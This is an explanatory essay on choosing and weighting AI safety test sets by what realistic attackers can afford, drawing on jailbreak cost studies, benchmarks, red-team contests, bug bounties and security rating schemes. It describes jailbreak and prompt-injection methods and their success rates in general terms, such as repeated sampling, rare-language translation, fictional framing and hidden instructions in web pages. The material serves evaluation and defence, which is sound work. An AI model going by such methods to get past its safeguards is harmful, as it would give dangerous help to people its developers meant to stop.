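# Building AI Safety Test Sets from What Attackers Can Afford

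## Safety test sets and the attackers they stand for

Companies that release AI models try to keep people from using them to do harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computers. The measures they use, called safeguards, include training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and comes out, and banning accounts. Developers and outside evaluators test safeguards by attacking them, and a safety test set is the collection of attacks they use. Each test case is one attack attempt, made up of a harmful goal and a method for pursuing it. Most sets consist of attacks that were easy to collect, such as published prompts or competition entries. Their builders could instead start by stating what money, time, skill, access, data and computing power a realistic attacker has, and then choose or weight the test cases to match.

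The choice matters because a model can block nearly every attack on a fixed list and still be cheap to break for someone who keeps trying. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against each of four leading models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which here meant more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, from chemical weapons to hacking. Only 18 of the 1,000 met that bar against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an attacker drawing at random from the same pool would still find a universal jailbreak after spending about $278 on average. For Grok 4.5, which had 63 universal jailbreaks, the average cost of finding one was $58. The testers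 found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's shorter account of the work, puts the likely cost of finding one for those models above $14,000, if one exists at all. These costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone who had to build the tools first would pay more, and a skilled attacker might well pay less.

Newer models also have low rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would give an attacker roughly even odds against GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably aren't, because some requests may fail every time, and the developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth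 attempt. Still, a 1.4% rate is much less reassuring against an attacker who will keep trying than against one who gives up after a few attempts.

### How a safety test runs

A test starts from a harmful goal, usually written as a plain request, such as one for help setting up a phishing website. Someone has to check that the goal is harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests filed under political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. A test that includes requests like these counts some useful answers as safety failures.

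The tester then applies an attack method. The simplest is to send the request unchanged, and other methods disguise it or surround it with a misleading context. A static attack stays the same however the target responds. In an adaptive attack, a person or another program revises the attempt in response to the particular defence. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are often more complex and expensive, so their $278 figure covers only static attacks.

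Next the target responds, and the choice of target also depends on the attacker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a model safety index, tests proprietary models through the developer's own service. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, by running them locally without safety filters, to simulate what a motivated person could do with them.

A judge, human or automated, decides whether the response gave the harmful help the attack sought. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will then average

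TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The tester still reports success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are more often false alarms on the first and more often misses on the second.

The score is usually an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model gives the harmful help requested. Studies differ in what they count as a case. Many count each goal as one case and treat it as met if any of several tries succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The rate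 depends on what is counted even within a single contest. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 2.8% of some 5.7 million attempts broke a model, while 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke one at least once. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as estimates of different quantities and recommends that testers fix the number of attempts beforehand, so that nobody can pick a flattering number afterwards.

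Tests of monitors work the same way until the last step. A monitor checks users' requests or a model's outputs and flags suspected misuse. Testers count both the attacks it misses and the innocent users it flags. The second count makes it important to know the base rate, which is the share of real traffic that is malicious. If one request in a million is malicious, false alarms will far outnumber true ones even if their rate is tiny.

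### The weights inside every rate

Suppose a test set has n cases, of which n(a) belong to attack type a, and attacks of that type succeed at the rate s(a). Adding up the successes and dividing by n gives the reported rate:

R = Σ w(a)·s(a), where w(a) = n(a)/n.

The weight w(a) is the share of the test set that attack type a takes up. Any single overall rate depends on a set of weights, and changing them can change the rate a lot. Timm and colleagues ran 500 jailbreaks that experts had helped to compose, in addition to their 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of the 500 (46.2%) were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. Pooling the two batches as they stand gives a rate of ⅔ × 1.8% + ⅓ × 46.2%, or 16.6%. Batches of equal size would have given 24% for the same model.

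One might reply that the level hardly matters as long as the ranking survives. In FAR.AI's data it largely does: across the two weaker models and five domains, random and expert-guided attacks found the same weak spots, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But this is not something to count on. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, allowed ten tries at each of 200 harmful requests, against a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B and against a version of it with extra safety training. The success rates were:

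| Attack type | Qwen3-4B | Safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, which uses the model's internal numbers | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting of the request by a second model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

If the three types get equal weight, the safety-trained version does slightly worse than the other version, at 75% against 73%. Without gradient search, it does clearly better, at 79% against 92%. Leaving out gradient search can be reasonable, because an attacker who can only type into a chat window has no access to the model's internal numbers. Such an attacker could still prepare the attack on an open model and carry it over, which worked for 15% of requests when Ehghaghi and colleagues tried it on a different pair of models. So we cannot tell which version is safer without specifying the attacker.

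A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have, meaning money, time, skill, access, data and compute. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define a threat model by a criterion for success, a distribution over harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources. Together these define the probability that an attack succeeds in the real world, and the success rate measured on a test set is an estimate of that probability. Without a threat model, the measured rate describes only the cases in the set.

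A convenience sample is a set of test cases chosen because they were easy to get, rather than because they represent a stated population. Like any other set, it has weights, but its builder has chosen them without saying so, and perhaps without noticing. This can happen in a curated set, whose cases researchers wrote or selected by hand, or in a crowd-sourced set, whose cases were submitted by volunteers, paid workers or contestants. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Singapore's government technology agency that shows how easily it could happen. The team collected 1,600 basic prompts, then applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 more. In a pooled score, the templated prompts would carry 95% of the weight simply because each basic prompt produced many templated ones. Goh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the two levels separate.

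Weights may be chosen openly and still not reflect how attackers behave. Artificial Analysis combines how well models refuse harmful requests with how well they answer harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight because the harms are serious. That is a reasonable judgement about what matters, but it doesn't estimate what attackers will try.

### Three quantities a test can estimate

An evaluator with a clear threat model still has to decide what to measure. One option is the highest success rate that any attacker within the stated limits can reach. Another is the average success rate over the expected attackers, which is the weighted sum above with weights based on real attackers' habits. A third is how much money, time or computation an attacker uses before getting the harmful help once.

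These can disagree about which of two models is safer. Here is an invented case with three attack types.

| Attack type | Price of one try | Share of expected attackers | Success on Model X | Success on Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted template | $2 | 97% | 1% | 5% |
| Automated rewriting | $4 | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| Expert session | $500 | 1% | 50% | 80% |

With one try per request, attacks succeed on average 2.3% of the time against Model X and 5.8% against Model Y. The highest success rate is also lower for X, at 50% against 80%, so X looks safer. If attackers can try repeatedly and the tries are independent, the average cost of a success is the price of a try divided by its success rate. The cheapest way to break X is automated rewriting, at $10 per success, while the cheapest way to break Y is the template, at $40. X therefore costs a quarter as much to break, even though it is safer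 on the other two measures. Its average success rate barely reflects this weakness because few of the expected attackers use automated rewriting.

Limiting the cost of each try can also reverse the earlier order of X and Y. Excluding tries that cost more than $100 removes the expert sessions, and the highest rate is then 40% for X and 5% for Y.

A limit on the number of tries can have a similar effect. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two automated attacks on the model GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. With three other combinations of attack, model and judge, it took between 223 and 484 tries per request to succeed on 95% of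 requests.

With generous enough limits, the highest success rate no longer distinguishes between models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested could still be broken, but that the time needed for some models had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours in half a year. A table of highest rates would show 100% for every model and miss this improvement. Ehghaghi and colleagues criticize any success rate at a fixed number of tries for the same reason, because a model that complies at once and a model that complies only on the tenth request both score 100%. They propose using an older measure from computer security, the work factor, which is the effort an adversary needs to breach a system.

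Which quantity to estimate depends on the decision. If one success could kill many people, as with biological weapons, whoever decides on a release needs to know the highest success rate that the attackers in scope can reach, even if most of them are inept. The average suits harms that are frequent but individually smaller. A company needs to know what typical users try in order to estimate how much fraud will get past its filters or how many reviewers to hire. Goh and colleagues designed their test around the attacks that an average or reasonably knowledgeable person might attempt on a government chatbot.

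Cost is the natural measure for comparing models, since an attacker refused by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could use a shared minimum standard, built on such tests, in public procurement and in deciding where to spend limited testing budgets. Developers can also use cost to judge whether a new filter is worth its price. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should give up on perfect robustness and aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. That seems right for fraudsters, who want a return on their money. It is less convincing for attackers who have a state's budget, or who mean to kill and don't much care what it costs. For them, the highest rate is again the number needed.

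An engineer looking for a flaw to repair, for example, does not need a success rate and can start from a single working attack. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticisms because it serves as an existence proof. Other decisions require more information than a success rate provides. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

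*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, or to compare them across models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a new model with its predecessor. This can show that the new model is harder to break, but not whether breaking it costs more than a realistic attacker can pay.

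## Who is represented in curated and crowd-sourced test sets

How much each kind of case counts in a test set depends on how its builders found the cases. Researchers who write harmful requests themselves tend to cover what company policies forbid. Crowd workers try whatever earns them the most per hour, and contestants try whatever wins the prize. Presumably few of these people want to commit fraud or build a weapon, and only some real attackers behave much as they do.

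### Curated sets

The best-known curated sets list harmful goals but not attack methods. Whoever runs the test adds the methods, mostly from published papers, so a method's weight in the test depends partly on whether researchers found it worth publishing.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AdvBench to test a new automated attack. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed five at a time to a chatbot without safety training and asked it for ten more, until they had about 500. To compare attacks, they only needed requests that most models refuse when asked directly, and they did not claim to settle what a model should refuse.

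AdvBench represents attackers poorly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, nearly 5% of the set, because the chatbot that wrote them repeated itself. They also found vague and unanswerable requests in other test sets, such as "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" with no symptoms given. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) drew 20 AdvBench requests at random, and one of the researchers tried to answer these with Google. Ten minutes of searching was enough for half of them, and an attacker has little reason to jailbreak a model for those.

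HarmBench was their replacement. Several of the researchers wrote its 510 requests by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. The set therefore represents those companies' concerns, which only partly match what attackers want. For example, 100 of the requests, about a fifth, ask for copyrighted material. Another 100 come with a background document, such as a voter's personal details to use in a misleading email. The searcher could answer none of the 20 sampled from these.

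When building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues also removed requests that many people make for good reasons, such as how to insert custom DNA into a virus. This is reasonable, since a developer would not want to refuse every biology student. But it means HarmBench does not represent a skilled attacker, who can ask for such things one innocent-looking step at a time.

For *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) assembled a smaller set of 100 requests in ten categories taken from OpenAI's policies. They wrote 55 themselves and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and an earlier competition. They made sure no request repeated another and a model could fulfil each one in text. They also paired each with a harmless request on the same subject, so testers can tell whether a model is refusing the harmful request or anything on that subject. Three experts who labelled sample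 responses agreed about 95% of the time. However, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt sets, notes that JailbreakBench's builders published no agreement statistic for individual prompts.

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests, 70% of them new. They checked that leading models refused each request and that it was specific enough to judge. They also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. Mazeika and colleagues counted this same property as a fault in AdvBench. Each choice suits its purpose, but an expert attacker already knows what an hour's search would turn up, and so has no reason to make any request in StrongREJECT. The set also has at least 50 requests in each of six categories, so every category carries between 16%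 and 20% of the weight. Real attackers are unlikely to be spread so evenly across categories such as violence and disinformation.

These four sets overlap a good deal, so a model that does well on all of them has not passed four independent tests. About a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of their requests on AdvBench and the same earlier competition.

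These lists best represent attackers who state a forbidden goal outright, in English, in one message. They give much less weight to people who hide their purpose, spread it over many messages, or make harmful requests that depend on local language and law. Goh and colleagues, who were testing chatbots for Singapore's government, warned that public sets may miss the attacks real users try, and recommended writing local cases where English-centred sets fall short.

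### One list, several success rates

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested whether a shared list of goals makes studies comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, they kept the list fixed and varied the attacks, models and judges. They used a set of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates, and ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, which gave 150 combinations of request and model for each attack. Three automated judges scored the results: one that looked only for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The table gives the success rates for three of the attacks.

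| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated responses and found that 31 only turned the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, so the phrase-matching judge counts it as a success. Souly and colleagues had run into the same problem two years earlier, when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for requests in Scots Gaelic and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. An attacker would soon drop this method, but a test with a lenient judge ranks it among the most serious threats.

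The ranking also changed when the number of tries changed. Against the model Vicuna, repeated rewriting of the request beat the fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then gave the scenarios five tries instead of one and cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, and the scenarios won by 66% to 16%. Because they changed two things about rewriting at once, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of tries.

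In their last experiment, they used no attack method and sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. With one try per request, all three judges had scored the model at 0%. After 100 tries, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. This attacker needs patience and an account that nobody closes, but no skill. A test that tries each plain request once does not represent this attacker.

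These rates may not hold for current commercial models, because Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models on 50 requests, ran the main experiment once, and used the same language model as a judge and as a helper in two of the attacks. The reversals still show that two studies can use the same list of goals and reach different conclusions about which attack is stronger.

### Crowd workers, contestants and bounty hunters

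Asking many people to attack a model should supply attack methods as well as goals. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large example, a collection of 38,961 attacks on models at Anthropic. The researchers hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per five conversations. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but raters who reviewed a sample agreed only moderately on what counted as success.

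Paying workers by the piece affected what they tried. Some wrote a template asking for a word that insults a given group and begins with a given letter, then reused it with different groups and letters. In a labelled sample, discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects, while terrorism was rare. Nobody in the collection asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether workers who asked about explosives or drugs knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. The data are therefore a good source on people who want a chatbot to be offensive, but a poor one on people who need technical help.

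A small group did most of the work. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. A standard way to express such concentration is the effective number of participants,

N = 1 / Σ p(i)²,

where p(i) is the share of attempts made by person i. If 50 people made 80% of the attempts, N can be no higher than about 77, so the 324 workers offer at most the variety of 77 equally active ones. Success can be concentrated too, as in Gray Swan's November contest, where about three-quarters of the participants never broke a model.

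Competitions pay prizes instead of piece rates, and contestants adapt to the scoring. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people, who wrote over 600,000 prompts. The task was prompt injection, getting a model to disregard its developer's instructions. Contestants had to make the model print a harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key, so that they wouldn't produce anything dangerous. GPT-3 received 10% of the prompts in the practice area, although it was the default choice and the organisers had expected most people to attack it. They had doubled the points for beating ChatGPT and set aside a $2,000 prize for a third model, FLAN.

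Shorter prompts also scored higher in HackAPrompt, because the organisers wanted attacks that would survive a limit on prompt length. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Most criminals don't have these incentives to write short prompts.

Schulhoff and colleagues released two sets of prompts from the same contest. Contestants tried 560,161 prompts in the practice area, and 7.7% succeeded. They entered 41,596 prompts for a score, and 83.2% succeeded. The gap resembles the one between FAR.AI's random and expert-guided attacks. The practice prompts are closer to an attacker's attempts while searching for a method, and the scored entries are closer to what others could copy once someone has found one. Pooling the two sets would give a success rate of 13%, which isn't accurate for either situation.

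Gray Swan's contests now mostly concern AI agents, which browse the web and act for their users. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a Gray Swan contest on these attacks, with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after looking at the results, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts.

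Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week. The platform's community has about 15,000 members, but chief executive Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The crowd is therefore becoming more expert and less like the casual users whom earlier contests represented fairly well.

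The organizers of a bounty can also select the attackers. For the test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wanted universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It received 800 applications through the bounty company HackerOne and invited 405 people, chosen for their available time, experience and ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part. Each had to find one method that worked across ten questions, which is closer to what a serious attacker needs than a single offensive reply is. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate rests on fewer than 60 survey responses, since Anthropic paid $50 for each and just under $3,000 in total.

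These hours are a useful measure of effort, but they come from people whom Anthropic had screened for good character and given permission to attack. A malicious chemist could be worse at jailbreaking but much better at judging which partial answers are useful. Some bounty participants may not have been attacking at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in a later round, Anthropic counted queries only from users whose requests its filters had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might be using the programme for other purposes.

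### Cases from real traffic

A company that already runs a monitor can collect cases from its own users. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) did this with customers of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It released six test sets from traffic between April and June, one for each threat the monitor had handled badly. Their sizes vary with how often each threat appeared.

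| Threat | Harmful cases | Share of all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about which country a place belongs to | 2,034 | 38.9% |
| Harmful requests presented as role-play | 1,260 | 24.1% |
| Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 1,039 | 19.9% |
| Harmful requests in mathematical notation | 413 | 7.9% |
| Help with gambling | 357 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 | 2.4% |

At last, it seems, the weights come from real users. Goh and colleagues make the same case for uneven sets, on the grounds that the imbalance may reflect how common and how serious each risk is. But Ming and colleagues describe the harmful cases as those that the monitor let through. If so, the number of cases of a threat a depends on two things:

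n(a) ∝ f(a)·m(a),

where f(a) is how often the threat occurs and m(a) is the share of it that the monitor misses. Suppose, for example, that one threat appears 1,000 times a month and the monitor misses 10% of it, while another appears 200 times and the monitor misses 90%. The first contributes 100 cases and the second 180, so the rarer threat gets almost twice the weight. That suits a team deciding what to repair. For estimating what attackers try, somebody has to divide by the miss rate first.

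Even that correction may not be enough, because the role-play set does not quite fit the description. The monitor Sangfor was using at the start catches 97% of the set's harmful cases, so either a later version let through cases that the first would have caught, or some cases entered the set another way.

Sets like these also reflect the customers and rules of one business. The largest set concerns territorial claims, a category that follows Chinese content rules and that few Western developers would put first. The sets can also miss rare attackers. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harm passes a cluster of unusual conversations to human reviewers only once it contains at least 30 conversations, so it would overlook one careful person with an original method. Unlike logs of known criminals' use, this kind of traffic seldom reveals what a user meant to do with the answer.

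For comparison, Ming and colleagues built three more sets, of 500, 529 and 500 cases, by reproducing published attacks. The researchers chose these sizes, which don't reflect how often anyone uses the attacks.

### What these sets do well

A fixed test set allows one group to check another's work. Mazeika and colleagues found that, before HarmBench, researchers had evaluated automated attacks in at least nine different ways, with little overlap in what they compared. Changing how much text the target model was allowed to write could change the success rate by up to 30 percentage points. Chao and colleagues later archived attack prompts, along with the models' responses and the number of queries used, because many earlier researchers had withheld their prompts. An evaluator who builds cases around a private threat model makes the work much harder for other groups to check, unless the cases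 are published too.

Fixed sets also let researchers track one system over time. Sangfor retrained its monitor six times. Because retraining on new threats may make a monitor worse at detecting old ones, Ming and colleagues ran every version on the same six public sets. No score moved by more than about three points between the first version and the last, which is good evidence that the monitor had kept its general ability. These scores don't measure how well it handles attackers who adapt to it. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks prepared on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker who studies the defence can achieve.

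Contest results are harder to compare from one round to the next. Gray Swan repeated its agent contest several times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from Reflection AI. If attackers succeed less often in a later round, the models may be safer, the scenarios may be harder, or the best contestants may not have taken part. One remedy is to keep the attacks so that testers can run them unchanged on later models. Gray Swan did this in the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by adding submissions to public benchmarks.

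The best argument for open contests is that contestants invent new attacks. HackAPrompt's organisers followed what they believed was best practice in writing their ten challenges, but contestants solved nine within a few days. They also invented a type of attack the organisers had never seen, which exploits the limit on how much text a model can handle. Successful contestants can also have unexpected backgrounds. The most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a ranking of attackers by technical training would have placed near the bottom.

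Crowd workers also miss some attacks. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the crowd workers' 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having people work through a list of known attack types and also letting them look for others.

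## Describing a realistic attacker by money, skill, access and data

The word "realistic" gives a tester little guidance. One tester might picture a teenager with a free account and another a criminal with a month to spare, and both could truthfully report that they had tested against a realistic attacker. A usable description determines which test cases to include by setting limits, such as how many hours the tester can work, how much they can spend, and which tools and accounts they can use.

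In symbols, let cₖ(a) be the amount of resource k that attack a needs, and let rₖ be the amount the attacker has. The attacks in scope are

A(r) = {a : cₖ(a) ≤ rₖ for every resource k}.

Skill and access come in levels rather than amounts, but the levels are ordered, so the definition still works. An attacker with at least as much money, skill, access and data as another can carry out all of the other's attacks, so the first attacker's highest success rate is at least as high. Many pairs of attackers can't be ranked this way. A resentful employee has more access than a criminal gang but much less money, and each can carry out attacks the other can't. Any scheme that puts attackers on a single scale needs a way to rank such pairs.

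### Points for time, skill and equipment

The most detailed scheme comes from Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. When evaluators find a possible attack on a product, they score what the attack requires.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and exploit the weakness | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 after half a year |
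| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attack's point total determines the kind of attacker needed to carry it out: Basic up to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic from 10 to 13, Moderate from 14 to 19, High from 20 to 24, and Beyond High from 25. The developer chooses in advance which attackers the product should withstand. If the developer claims it resists High attackers, one working attack that scores 21 points fails it. An attack that scores 25 points is reported as a residual weakness, and the product can still pass.

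Applying this to a language model takes some interpretation. Suppose an expert spends two months developing a universal jailbreak from public information on an ordinary computer, and tests it with thirty accounts over three weeks. If accounts count as samples of the product, the opportunity is moderate, and the total is 7 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 17 points, a Moderate attack. If the expert then publishes the jailbreak as a tool, a layman can use it in an afternoon from one account, for a total of 1 point. The attack is now rated Basic, although the model has not changed. Common Criteria notes that people sometimes distribute attack tools that need little expertise. A score therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it when new tools come out.

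The opportunity factor could also account for monitoring. Common Criteria treats an attack as impossible if the defender would certainly interrupt it, for example when guards patrol a building too often for the attack to be completed. It does not apply this reasoning to products that people can reach remotely over a network. The same exception seems right for chatbots, because a banned user can often open another account. A ban therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

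Attackers with the same total score can differ in ways that matter to a tester. A layman who needs three months scores 10 points, as does an expert who needs a week and some restricted documents. Both attacks are rated Enhanced-Basic, but a test set for patient amateurs would be very different from one for well-informed experts. The standard also lets a developer specify the factors separately, which is the better option for building test sets.

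The point values are "not mathematically proven", and under Common Criteria evaluators may need to adjust them for each technology. The smartcard industry has done so. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, draws on the industry's experience of evaluations and includes worked ratings for removing a chip's packaging. A version for language models would need separate entries for training data and computing power. In the general table, computing power comes under equipment. A network of hundreds of PCs is classed as specialised and gets 4 points, the same as a month's work, though an attacker can now rent that much computing power by the hour.

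Common Criteria leaves motivation out of its point score because, except at the extremes, an attacker's motivation is hard to convert into a probability of attack. The score measures what an attack requires, so it can't be used to weight an average over expected attackers.

### Five sizes of operation

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of attackers' operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to help companies protect the files that contain a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

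| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
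| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades |

A tester can apply these limits almost directly, which makes them much more useful than a word like "sophisticated". But the budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so someone with $50,000 falls in the same level as a gang with $1 million. This gap matters for jailbreaks because FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is just above OC2's budget and a tiny fraction of OC3's.

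The levels describe operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group making an untargeted, low-priority attack counts as OC2, so the label "state attacker" isn't enough to determine which level to test.

RAND acknowledges that a single scale oversimplifies attackers. For example, it puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although insiders have far less money and expertise. This grouping may be convenient for a security manager planning a budget, but a tester would still need separate cases for insiders and syndicates.

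Budgets are least informative for states. RAND gives the example of an attack on the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already owns one can use it again for much less. OC4's $10 million therefore covers spending on a single operation and excludes the cost of what the state has already built.

The definitions are based on judgement rather than counts of real attackers. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also warns that judging by known attacks underestimates the strongest operations, because many of them never become public.

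Attackers at higher levels don't always use cleverer methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which ways of stealing research ideas were feasible at each level. The experts thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and gullible staff, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes. RAND's earlier work on model weights listed 38 types of attack, and only eight were likely to be infeasible up to OC3 but feasible above it. So a test set for a state team should contain most of the cheap attacks as well as some expensive ones.

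However, these lists cover ways to steal things. RAND left out training data poisoning and most attacks that work through a model's prompts. People who test for misuse can borrow the limits on staff, time and money, but they have to write their own list of methods.

### A line the defender has to hold

Nuclear security uses a single threshold for attacker strength rather than a scale like RAND's. Regulators in many countries give plant operators a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant's guards, barriers and computer defences must be able to stop. It typically covers the attackers' number, weapons, training and help from insiders. Operators plan and rehearse for those attackers, and the state takes responsibility for anything stronger.

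AI developers could divide responsibility in the same way, for example by committing to stop attackers up to OC3 and stating openly that they rely on governments to stop more capable ones. They would find it harder to justify copying the nuclear model's secrecy. Nuclear regulators keep many details from the public so that attackers can't plan around them, but outside researchers can't check an AI safety claim without knowing which attackers it covers.

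The comparison with a nuclear plant doesn't hold for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its filters, its monitor and its power to ban people, while a plant keeps its guards. The model's training alone then has to meet whatever standard the developer sets.

### What Europe's code asks of developers

European rules leave most of this description to the developer. Appendix 3.2 of the safety and security chapter in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the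 way the companies expect people to use the model. They can, for instance, vary the computation a model spends on an answer, give it tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

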